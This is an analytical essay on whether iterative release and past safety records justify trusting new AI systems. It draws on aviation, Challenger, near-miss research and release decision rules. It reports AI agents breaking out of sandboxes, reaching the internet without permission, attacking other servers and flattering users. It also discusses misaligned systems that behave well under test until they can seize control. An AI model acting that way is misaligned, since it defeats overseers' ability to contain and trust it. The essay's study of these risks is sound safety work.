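Anthropic proposes checking the whole set of tests by having a red team deliberately build misaligned models that try to get past them. If one succeeds, the tests need improving. If none does, Anthropic considers this only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

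### Not knowing what to look for

Some failures go unnoticed because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works, the user shares the plans online, and the world gets clean power. The user never asked whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, so the AI never mentioned that they could. Testing the generator as a power source would not reveal the danger, and nobody can recall plans that are already on thousands of computers.

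The example is persuasive about irreversible release, but less persuasive about reviewers not knowing what to ask. Risk inventories already include weapons, so a reviewer who used one would probably ask about bombs. Wentworth's deeper worry is that the next dangerous question may not be on any list.

Asking an AI system what to ask may not solve this. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy mix manure, charcoal and sulphur, which looks no more threatening to him than a ritual. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and to test the claims he would have to follow an adviser's instructions for mixing explosives at home. An adviser's warnings wouldn't help people much unless they already trusted it.

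Leaded petrol is the historical example. It made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test did not show what it would do to people. Trial and error eventually revealed the harm, but only after decades of widespread use had exposed much of the world's population to lead.

Other gaps in testing close quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected people to exchange more than a few messages with it. Google had seemingly never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. In both cases users found the fault, and the uses were not very consequential. These cases differ from leaded petrol mostly in how soon the harm appeared and whether the people who saw it could connect it to the cause.

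### Whether early failures stay small

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society already limits how fast AI can spread where mistakes have serious consequences. Their best example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could go through its cycle of trial and improvement in hours. A similar cycle took self-driving cars more than two decades, because developers couldn't put many more cars on the road until the previous round had shown that it was safe. Regulation can also add limits after a failure. Automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and new rules then introduced circuit breakers, which interrupt trading when prices move too fast.

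These limits exist, but they don't hold in every case. Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis predictor to illustrate why complex models spread slowly in medicine, yet hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers found how poorly it worked. They also expect most risk to come from using AI rather than developing it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the break-in. The affected companies did recover, which supports the premise for a failure of that size.

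Barak offers a different reason to expect recovery, which is that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present arsenal, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Similarly, one misaligned system would face many others working for defenders. Barak also thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard to carry out.

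This reasoning depends on the defenders' systems not having the same fault as the attacker's. Millions of copies of one model, or different models trained by similar methods, may well fail in the same circumstances. A reader of Barak's post raised another problem, that technology seems to keep increasing the number of people one malicious person can kill. If attacking gets easier faster than defending does, having more defenders may not be enough.

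OpenAI accepts that AI failures could be as severe as an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". In its July 2026 defence of iterative deployment, it also says that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks. Good outcomes from early releases are therefore weak evidence of how bad the first failure of a much more capable system would be.

### The first critical try

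Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, makes a stronger objection. He argues that developers may at some point build a system that could permanently disempower or kill everyone if it were misaligned. They would have to align that system correctly on the first try, because after a failure nobody would be left in a position to repair it and try again.

Critics separate this from a second claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment before the critical try. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, accepts the first claim but rejects the second, and thinks Yudkowsky often conflates them. Researchers can learn about alignment from ordinary experiments that can fail safely. They can deliberately build small models that show a suspected failure and compare ways of detecting it. They can also set standards for understanding a model's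 internal workings and test whether current methods meet them.

A rocket has to work the first time it carries a crew, but engineers can launch it empty beforehand. The empty launch is informative because the engines work the same way whether or not anyone is aboard. A test of a very capable AI system may be a poorer guide to the first deployment that has to go right, because the test gives the system no real opportunity to take control. A misaligned system that recognises this has a reason to behave well until it has such an opportunity.

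The dispute is therefore about how closely researchers can make their experiments resemble the case that matters. Yudkowsky's first claim is right if such a system is possible, and Christiano is also right that needing to succeed the first time doesn't make earlier practice useless. Christiano's own concern is largely institutional. Designers can't build a working aircraft without solving the problem of flight, but AI developers could build a dangerous system without solving alignment. The results of earlier experiments may also be ambiguous enough for each company to choose the interpretation it prefers.

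Developers can make the critical step smaller by adding fewer new abilities at a time, starting with a contained system and a few trusted users, and waiting for results before going further. People could also hand over control of important functions gradually, in which case there may be no single moment when everything depends on one system. That would give them more chances to notice trouble, but no obvious point at which to stop and make a final check.

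### Whether lessons carry over

Barak openly states the assumption behind this premise, which is that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, a safety method that works today has a fair chance of working on future systems, and one that shows no sign of working today is unlikely to work later. OpenAI's 2025 statement relies on a similar assumption of continuity. The company called its release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected sudden progress saw a danger where others saw a chance to learn.

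Even when AI progress is gradual on average, a particular behaviour can change suddenly. Concluding from OpenAI's earlier models that its sandbox was strong enough for the long-running model would have been a mistake, though the newer model may not have been radically different in other ways. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

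Anthropic expects its plan to reach a limit once AI systems reason much better than people. Current methods may no longer align those systems, and the systems may find ways past the tests that no human red team would have tried. Anthropic hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy systems at the level of human experts that can do much of the safety research for the next stage.

Barak thinks powerful agents will probably be in wide use by the time an AI system can do expert safety research without help, because abilities improve unevenly and many companies compete. Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem, since much of the work is building monitoring and other infrastructure in advance. These are serious objections to waiting for automated researchers, but weaker objections to using them as they gradually improve, which Barak supports.

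Developers could measure how well lessons from one model carry over to the next. Suppose a company builds a monitor that catches 95% of the misbehaviours planted in one model, then tests it unchanged on each new model before improving it. If the monitor caught 93% and 92% on the next two models, that would be good evidence that lessons carry over. If it caught 80% and 50%, success with earlier models would be a poor reason to trust the next release. The planted misbehaviours would have to become more sophisticated as the models did, or the results would overstate how well the monitor works on newer models.

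### Whether repair keeps pace

People may keep using a system long after its faults are known. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020. Epic's old sepsis predictor likewise stayed in use for years after a better version came out. An AI company can replace a model on its own servers in a day, but it can't do the same for software inside a hospital or a model that people have downloaded.

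The total number of failures also depends on how fast use grows. If failures per task fell by 9% a year, as deaths per passenger-kilometre did in aviation, but the number of tasks doubled every year, total failures would grow by about 82% a year. To keep the total steady, failures per task would have to halve each year.

OpenAI found in 2026 that its safeguards had fallen behind. It slowed the growth of its models after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had tightened its security requirements, and in August a significant amount of work was still paused until staff had moved it to safer environments. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

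The slowdown is evidence against the premise at OpenAI's earlier pace, but it also shows that a developer can change its pace. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could help repairs keep up with new abilities. The safeguards would then depend partly on whether the models doing the repairs can be trusted.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) takes a stricter view than OpenAI's 2025 statement. Pachocki writes, in translation, that no laboratory, including OpenAI, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to expand responsibly at full speed for long, and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. This is a personal position, but Pachocki is the chief scientist of the company most associated with iterative deployment, and doesn't think repair is keeping up.

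### Whether developers have reason to repair

Even Wentworth accepts that companies repair faults that annoy their customers. They have less incentive to repair faults that customers enjoy, such as flattery, or faults that harm other people. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly for the drivers who bought it, but it polluted the air that everyone breathed. Similarly, an AI agent that attacks another company's servers to finish a job may please the person who assigned the job.

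Barak warns that markets may also react too slowly. Safety will become more valuable to customers as AI does more important work, but building it takes time, and companies may not start early enough. Barak therefore wants them to always devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and other protections.

The way a company describes iteration can also affect its incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the company's 2025 statement for subtly favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The statement doesn't set out such a rule, and its principles include acting before risks fully materialise. But the temptation Brundage identifies is real. If a company learns by releasing, any argument for delay can look like an argument against learning, and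 the people who are worried have to prove their case.

Competition discourages developers from stopping. According to Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), Pachocki's position is that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but can't solve the problem alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposes a series of thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going on. OpenAI argues there that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. In a separate policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to help change the incentives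 so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

OpenAI would hardly need shared rules if competition already gave every developer enough reason to repair its systems. A market leader may want such rules because they slow its rivals, but OpenAI has also paused work to its own disadvantage. Its proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

### What each side has established

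The five premises can be partly tested. The observations below would not refute the whole argument by themselves, but each would be a reason to stop relying on one of its premises for the systems concerned.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Failures become visible | Outsiders keep finding serious faults that had been in a developer's own records for months |
| Early failures are recoverable | A new kind of failure causes irreversible harm on its first occurrence, or only luck prevents it |
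| Lessons carry over | Unchanged safeguards catch far fewer failures in each new model |
| Repair keeps pace | Faulty versions remain in wide use for longer than it takes for major new abilities to arrive |
| Developers have reason to repair | Companies leave known faults in place when repair would cost them users and outsiders bear the harm |

Some evidence of this kind already exists. The public learned of the German wiki posts from outside researchers. The long-running model's escape shows that confidence in a safeguard may not be justified after the model changes, and the old sepsis predictor shows how long a system can stay in use after a fault in it is known. Irreversible harm on a first occurrence is the hardest to use as a test, because by the time anyone observes it, it is too late to help the people affected.

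The argument for repeated release and repair is strong for failures that appear soon after release and that people can recognise and undo. Examples include a customer assistant that gives answers in the wrong format and a chatbot that behaves strangely in long conversations. Repairing such failures quickly is often better than spending months on extra testing. The argument holds as long as fixes reach most users before the next large change and measurements on successive models show that old safeguards still work.

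Critics have shown that more rounds of release don't help with harm that is irreversible or too slow to notice, and that they can make things worse if training removes only the signs of a fault. They haven't shown that experiments on weaker systems are useless or that iteration is almost certain to fail. But before first releasing a system that might cause irreversible harm, a developer would need evidence of safety that doesn't depend on repairing the system afterwards. That evidence might come from limits on what the system can reach, or from tests in which researchers deliberately tried to produce the failure.

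## What surviving past failures proves

Companies that have released AI systems for several years have recovered from many failures, as OpenAI did after GPT-4o's flattery, the unauthorised NanoGPT submission and the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a record is a good reason to trust the next release if the new system closely resembles the earlier ones and the recoveries owed little to luck, but both conditions are hard to check.

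### Service experience in aviation

Commercial aviation is the best example of a record that deserves trust. In 1929 it had 51 fatal accidents, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017), in *Book Review*. At that rate, a 1,000-mile flight would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident. The modern rate is about one fatal accident in 16 million flights.

John Downer, who studies technology and its regulation at the University of Bristol, thinks people misunderstand how the industry achieved this. Tests can't demonstrate the required billion hours between failures, so engineers use redundancy to reach that figure in their calculations. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two independent parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. But parts are rarely fully independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a plane that has just lost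 one engine to a bird is more likely than usual to lose the other.

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) concludes that these tests and calculations can't justify a figure of one in a billion, yet airliners turn out to be about as reliable as regulators predict. He argues this is because regulators, in practice, look at how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the changes won't make things worse, and assume the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old.

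This works because new airliners differ so little from old ones. Electronic flight controls and composite materials save weight and fuel, but manufacturers didn't use them in airliners until military aircraft had used them for decades. Stable designs also keep old lessons useful. After two De Havilland Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Downer argues that most such lessons are very specific, so a manufacturer that changes the design loses many of them.

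Concorde could not rely on a stable design, because supersonic flight required a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. The airliner flew for 24 years without a fatal crash, until one caught fire on take-off from Paris in July 2000 and crashed. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total. By the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash would have ruled out only a crash rate above about 1 in 17,000. Concorde's clean record was therefore compatible with a much higher risk than that of an ordinary airliner, and Downer estimates that the aircraft was at least ten times less reliable.

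A good safety record can also outlast the practices that produced it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had failed to fit its bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer finds this more worrying than an exotic failure, because fitting bolts is among the easiest parts of making a reliable aircraft. He takes it as a sign that Boeing's culture had weakened. He acknowledges that one incident is thin evidence for that, but decades of safe flights are evidence about the company as it was when it built those planes, and it may have changed since.

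AI developers collect experience much faster than Concorde's operators did, since a popular chatbot can have more conversations in a minute than Concorde made flights in 27 years. They also change their products much faster than Boeing does. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5 within about seven months. The favourable reading of a record is therefore reasonable for a bank that has kept the same model, instructions and tools for a year, at least regarding failures common enough to have appeared in that time. It is much less reasonable for a developer whose next model can work alone for days, unlike its last one.

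### How much worse the next failure could be

Even when nothing changes, a record is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose a company has had 50 incidents and expects another 50. Assume that their severities are independent draws from one probability distribution, so that the next 50 are neither better nor worse than the last. The worst of all 100 is then equally likely to be any one of them, and has a 50% chance of being among the 50 still to come. More generally, if *n* incidents have happened and *m* more are coming, the chance that one of the new ones will be the worst so far is:

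m / (n + m)

If a company has had 50 incidents and the next ten come from the same distribution, there is a 1 in 6 chance that at least one of those ten will be worse than any of the first 50.

How much worse depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very severe incidents become rare. Losses from disasters often roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident is worse than *x* falls in proportion to 1/x^α. The number α is called the tail index, and a small index means that extreme losses are relatively common. Let *R* be the worst loss so far. Among incidents that exceed *R*, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is (R/x)^α, and the average loss works out as:

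R × α / (α − 1)

With an index of 1.5, the average cost of a record-breaking incident is 1.5/0.5, or three times the old record. If the worst incident so far cost $2 million, one that breaks the record will cost $6 million on average. Most will cost less than that, and half will cost less than about $3.2 million, but about 1 in 32 will cost more than $20 million. With an index of 3, the average would be only 1.5 times the old record, and with an index of 1 or less it would be infinite.

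Nobody knows the right Pareto index for AI failures, and incident databases are a poor source for estimating it because they contain only failures that became public. The assumption that conditions stay the same is also doubtful. If repairs halve the number of incidents, so that the company has 25 more instead of 50, the chance of a new record falls from a half to a third. But if there are again 50 incidents and each does twice as much damage, because customers trust the company's systems with more important work, the chance rises to about 74% with an index of 1.5. Past severities are useful mainly if the company knows which of these changes is larger.

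### Getting used to a warning

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had come back safely. The engineers studied the ring, judged that it had enough safety margin and relied on a second ring as a backup. As more damaged rings came back from later flights, the engineers came to expect damage.

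The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but each risk they accepted became the starting point for accepting the next. This makes the problem harder to prevent than recklessness, because a manager who checked whether staff had followed the rules would have found that they usually had.

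In one case, erosion had reached a third of the way through the ring's radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all. He argued that the damage showed engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not be sure that erosion on the next flight would stop at a third.

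The successful flights had also all launched in much warmer weather than *Challenger* did. The commission found heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or more, and on all 4 of those at 63°F (17°C) or less. *Challenger* took off when the air was about 36°F (2°C). The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them. All 24 earlier missions had returned, but their returns were little evidence that a launch in that cold would be safe.

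OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 were somewhat similar, since staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May and the tests continued. But according to OpenAI, its teams failed to share what they knew, whereas the people at NASA who accepted the damage had discussed it repeatedly. Better communication would help with OpenAI's problem but might do little for NASA's.

### Near misses that reassure

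A near miss can teach people that they were in danger or that they were safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested which lesson people draw. In their first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

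The later experiments measured people's own choices. In one, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could look up estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Feeling safer after a lucky escape could be sensible. Suppose someone thinks driving through a storm has either a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, and considers the two equally likely. The average risk is 25%. If the rover gets through three storms unharmed, the lower figure becomes more plausible, and by Bayes' rule the average falls to about 17%. But Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. Giving people accurate figures may therefore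 not be enough to stop a lucky escape from reassuring them.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Newswise describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which members of the public and professional risk experts made choices about flood insurance and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had been through a near miss were less willing to evacuate and bought less insurance than those who had not, and some bought none.

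The evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state soon afterwards. Researchers who studied both evacuations found that the false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran, a finding Dillon acknowledges in *Close encounters*.

Dillon attributes such differences to how people interpret an escape. People who see it as a disaster that the system withstood take fewer precautions next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more. Companies can therefore improve their incident reports with little effort by stating what prevented the harm. For example, staff who read only that OpenAI's long-running model failed to stop the processes on its machine may feel reassured, but if the report adds that only a timeout prevented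 the model from stopping them, staff have a reason to tighten the permissions.

The two readings aren't always equally accurate, though. If a firm's mail server blocks an agent from emailing the discount list, the firm can reasonably trust that control a little more. If the email fails because the agent mistyped the address, the firm has learned only that its agent will try to leak files.

### Failures that leave no survivors

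Some failures can't appear in anyone's record because they would have removed the people who keep it. Suppose 1,000 firms give an agent access to all their files, and at 50 of them it destroys the records and backups and the firm goes bankrupt. A survey of the remaining 950 would find no such case. This is called survivorship bias, and a researcher can correct it by starting from the original list of 1,000.

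Nobody can look back on a past in which humans went extinct. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom therefore argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that estimates of the risk of giant asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions will tend to be too low if they are based on the Earth's past. Suppose an eruption had a 50% chance of happening in some past period and would have left no human observers in 90% of cases. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 45 have an eruption and no people, and 5 have an eruption and people. Only 5 of the 55 histories with people, or about 9%, contain an eruption, so people looking back would usually see none even though the chance of one was 50%.

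In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody could discover a past catastrophe that wiped out all life, but argues that this doesn't work like survivorship bias and doesn't bias estimates made from the historical record.

The disagreement depends largely on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the eruption had either a 50% chance or a 1% chance of happening. A past with no eruption has a probability of 50% on the first hypothesis and 99% on the second, so observing one favours the second by about two to one, however deadly the eruption would have been. If people instead consider only histories in which they exist, the two probabilities become about 91% and 99.9%. A past with no eruption is then very weak evidence for the second hypothesis, and it is no evidence at all if the eruption would have killed everyone.

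Thomas's conclusion seems right for AI, where the people concerned existed before the risk did. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people who have lived through several years of AI releases can count their survival as some evidence that those releases were not extremely dangerous.

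Surviving past failures is weak evidence about smaller risks. If AI had a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, people would have only about a 3% chance of getting through five years, so survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. With an annual risk of 1 in 100, they would have about a 95% chance, and with 1 in 1,000, about 99.5%. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore little help in distinguishing between these two risks, although the difference matters a great deal over a century. Those years are also evidence only about the systems people were using at the time.

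### The doomed climber

A long record without a disaster could even be bad news, if safeguards have only postponed the failure until the system is more powerful. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher before she falls. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would then probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

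Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

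It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, because a sterile scalpel doesn't obviously become more dangerous over time.

**Certain failure.** People who reject the first premise may hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues call this Optimism and give three reasons to doubt it. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, defence will sometimes fall behind by chance.

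These are reasons to expect a substantial risk, but they don't make failure certain. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty over a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The risk probably can't keep falling forever, because people make mistakes. But if it halved each year until it levelled off at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a failure within a century would still be only about 3%. People could also stop making AI more powerful. Failure would still be possible, but its potential severity would stop growing. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a decision not to build extremely powerful AI among the replies that deserve more work.

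The argument can still hold if the later disaster is unlikely rather than certain. Suppose that without safety measures AI will kill 10,000 people soon, and that with them it may kill all 8 billion later. The measures reduce expected deaths only if they keep the chance of the later disaster below 1 in 800,000. But this calculation assumes that the early disaster would have prevented the later one.

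**Worse with power.** That assumption is part of the second premise, and it is easier to accept for climbers than for AI. A climber who falls stops climbing, but AI developers usually carry on after a failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. If the larger disaster will happen anyway, allowing the smaller one only causes more deaths.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be larger, but it is clearly right to save it. They reply that nobody can be this sure of future AI disasters, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is possible, but then the benefit of the early disaster comes from what people learn from it. Elsewhere they argue that people will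 probably learn too slowly from AI failures to keep up, which weakens the case for letting small disasters happen.

Another way to reject this premise, which they call Mitigation, is to reduce the harm a failure does. They doubt that it could keep pace with very powerful AI, partly because nobody can reverse a death. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea even if it helped a climber go higher, because she could grab one if she fell. Backups that an agent can't reach and narrow permissions limit harm in the same way.

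The third premise needs to be true of safety measures in general, but it is true of only some. Training that makes an agent reliable enough for customers to trust it with their payroll helps it gain power, much as chalk helps a climber go higher. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding. But other measures limit power directly, such as pausing training or keeping an agent off the internet.

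They also consider several objections that look beyond the first failure, an approach they call Holism. One is that a more serious failure might teach people more, or even persuade them to stop climbing for good. They call this naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. Another is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They consider this a dangerous gamble.

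**Doing what makes things worse.** Cappelen and colleagues think it would be "a bit desperate" to escape the argument by denying the fourth premise, and they are probably right. But the premise covers only two options, giving a safety measure or withholding it. Anyone sure a climber will fall should take a third option and tell her to come down. For AI, that could mean keeping the safeguards and limiting the system's power. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research as a possible consequence of their argument.

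The argument therefore fails as a case against safety measures in general, but it is right that a good record can mislead. If a company gives its agents wider permissions every time their failure rate falls, the number of incidents may keep falling while the largest possible incident grows. To notice this, the company could record the most damage an agent could do with its current permissions and review that figure alongside the number of failures.

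## The value judgements in a decision to release

Two companies could run the same tests on the same system, agree on every result and still make opposite decisions about releasing it. They might disagree about how bad a failure would be or how much people lose while they wait for the system, and no safety test measures either of these.

### A rule for releasing

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *q* that its new system is unsafe. If it releases an unsafe system, the harm is *H*. If it withholds a safe one, the loss from the delay is *D*. Releasing a safe system and withholding an unsafe one both count as zero.

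The expected cost of releasing is qH, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − q)D. The company should therefore withhold the system when:

qH > (1 − q)D

Adding qD to both sides gives q(D + H) > D, so the company should withhold when:

q > D / (D + H)

Suppose *q* is 5% and a needless delay would cost $1 million. If an unsafe release would do $9 million of harm, the ratio of *H* to *D* is 9:1 and the threshold is 10%. The company should release, because the expected cost is $450,000, compared with $950,000 for withholding. If the evidence about the system is the same but an unsafe release would do $99 million of harm, the ratio is 99:1 and the threshold falls to 1%. The expected cost of releasing rises to $4.95 million, so the company should withhold.

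These figures can also be used to estimate the value of further testing. With a perfect test, the company would release the system only if it was safe, and the expected cost would fall to zero. Such a test would be worth up to $450,000 in the first case and $950,000 in the second. Real tests are worth less, and a test that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing for this purpose.

Companies usually have other options besides releasing the system as it is and withholding it. If a safeguard cuts the possible harm from $99 million to $9 million, the company can release the system at the same 5% risk. It should work out the expected cost of each option, including a limited release.

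### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose an unsafe release would cause $99 million in harm, but the company would pay only a tenth of that, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. If it considers only its own costs, its threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. At a 5% risk, even if its staff read the evidence perfectly, it will release a system that it would have withheld if it had counted everyone's losses.

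The rule also ignores consent. A programmer who reads a warning and then gives a coding agent full access to a laptop has accepted some risk, but the customers whose records are in the programmer's database have not, and they probably don't know an agent is involved. Many people think imposing a risk on someone needs a better justification than offering it to someone who can refuse. An analyst could count harm to people who did not consent as three times as bad, but no test can show that three is the right number.

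Some harms may be wrong to allow however much other people would benefit. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing the technician would interrupt the broadcast. If enough people are watching, adding up their enjoyment will favour leaving the technician there, but Scanlon thinks the station should rescue the technician however large the audience is. Similarly, a bank shouldn't reveal a customer's balance just because other people would gain more than the customer would lose.

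Even when rights are at stake, someone has to decide how small the chance of an assistant revealing a balance must be. No test can show that the chance is zero, so a ban on any chance would rule out every assistant.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Testers might keep values out of their work by reporting the evidence and leaving managers to weigh the consequences. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible.

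Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A tester who calls a model "safe" is accepting a hypothesis in this sense.

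Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and other people can combine that probability with their own values. Jeffrey pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes. They need to be more certain that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus if it is for children than if it is for animals. No single standard of acceptance suits both uses, so the scientist should report the probability. Likewise, a developer could report a coding agent's failure rate and let a hospital and a hobbyist reach different decisions.

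Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting anything. Jeffrey may well be right about the logic, and the advice to report probabilities is good. But someone has to make many smaller decisions to produce the 5%.

### Choices inside the research

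Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to these smaller decisions in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of Douglas's examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990. Some slides were hard to classify, and the pathologists counted different numbers of tumours.

Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, but excluding them may leave people exposed to a poison. The pathologist has to choose before anyone can calculate a probability, so the result depends on that choice.

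In later work, Douglas distinguishes between two roles for values. Values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but they may not replace evidence, so scientists still can't report whatever suits them. A pathologist can reasonably be cautious about a possible poison, but can't count fewer tumours because the sponsor sells the substance.

Automated graders involve the same kind of choice. Suppose a grader scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how harmful it looks, and testers decide what score counts as a failure. The grader scores 100,000 replies, of which 100 are really harmful.

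| Score that counts as a failure | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 90 of 100 | 900 | 0.99% |
| 90 or more | 50 of 100 | 20 | 0.07% |

The true rate is 0.1%. If the company's limit is 0.08%, the lower cut-off will stop the release and the higher one will let it through, even though the model and the limit are the same in both cases.

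Jeffrey's advice helps here. People can check a sample of the flagged and unflagged replies, estimate how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, and correct the reported rate. The cut-off then matters much less. But the people checking still have to classify the doubtful replies, as the pathologists did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains several such choices. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For example, OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 to decide whether a rate had changed since the previous model, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If nothing had changed, this test would still flag up to about one category in ten by chance. The usual level is 0.05, so OpenAI accepted more false alarms in return for missing fewer real increases. This is cautious when the concern is a rise in harm, but it also makes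 the test more likely to show improvements that aren't real.

The test flagged a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI said the rate was still low and met its safety bar. Statistics can show that the rate probably rose, but not that 0.07% is acceptable.

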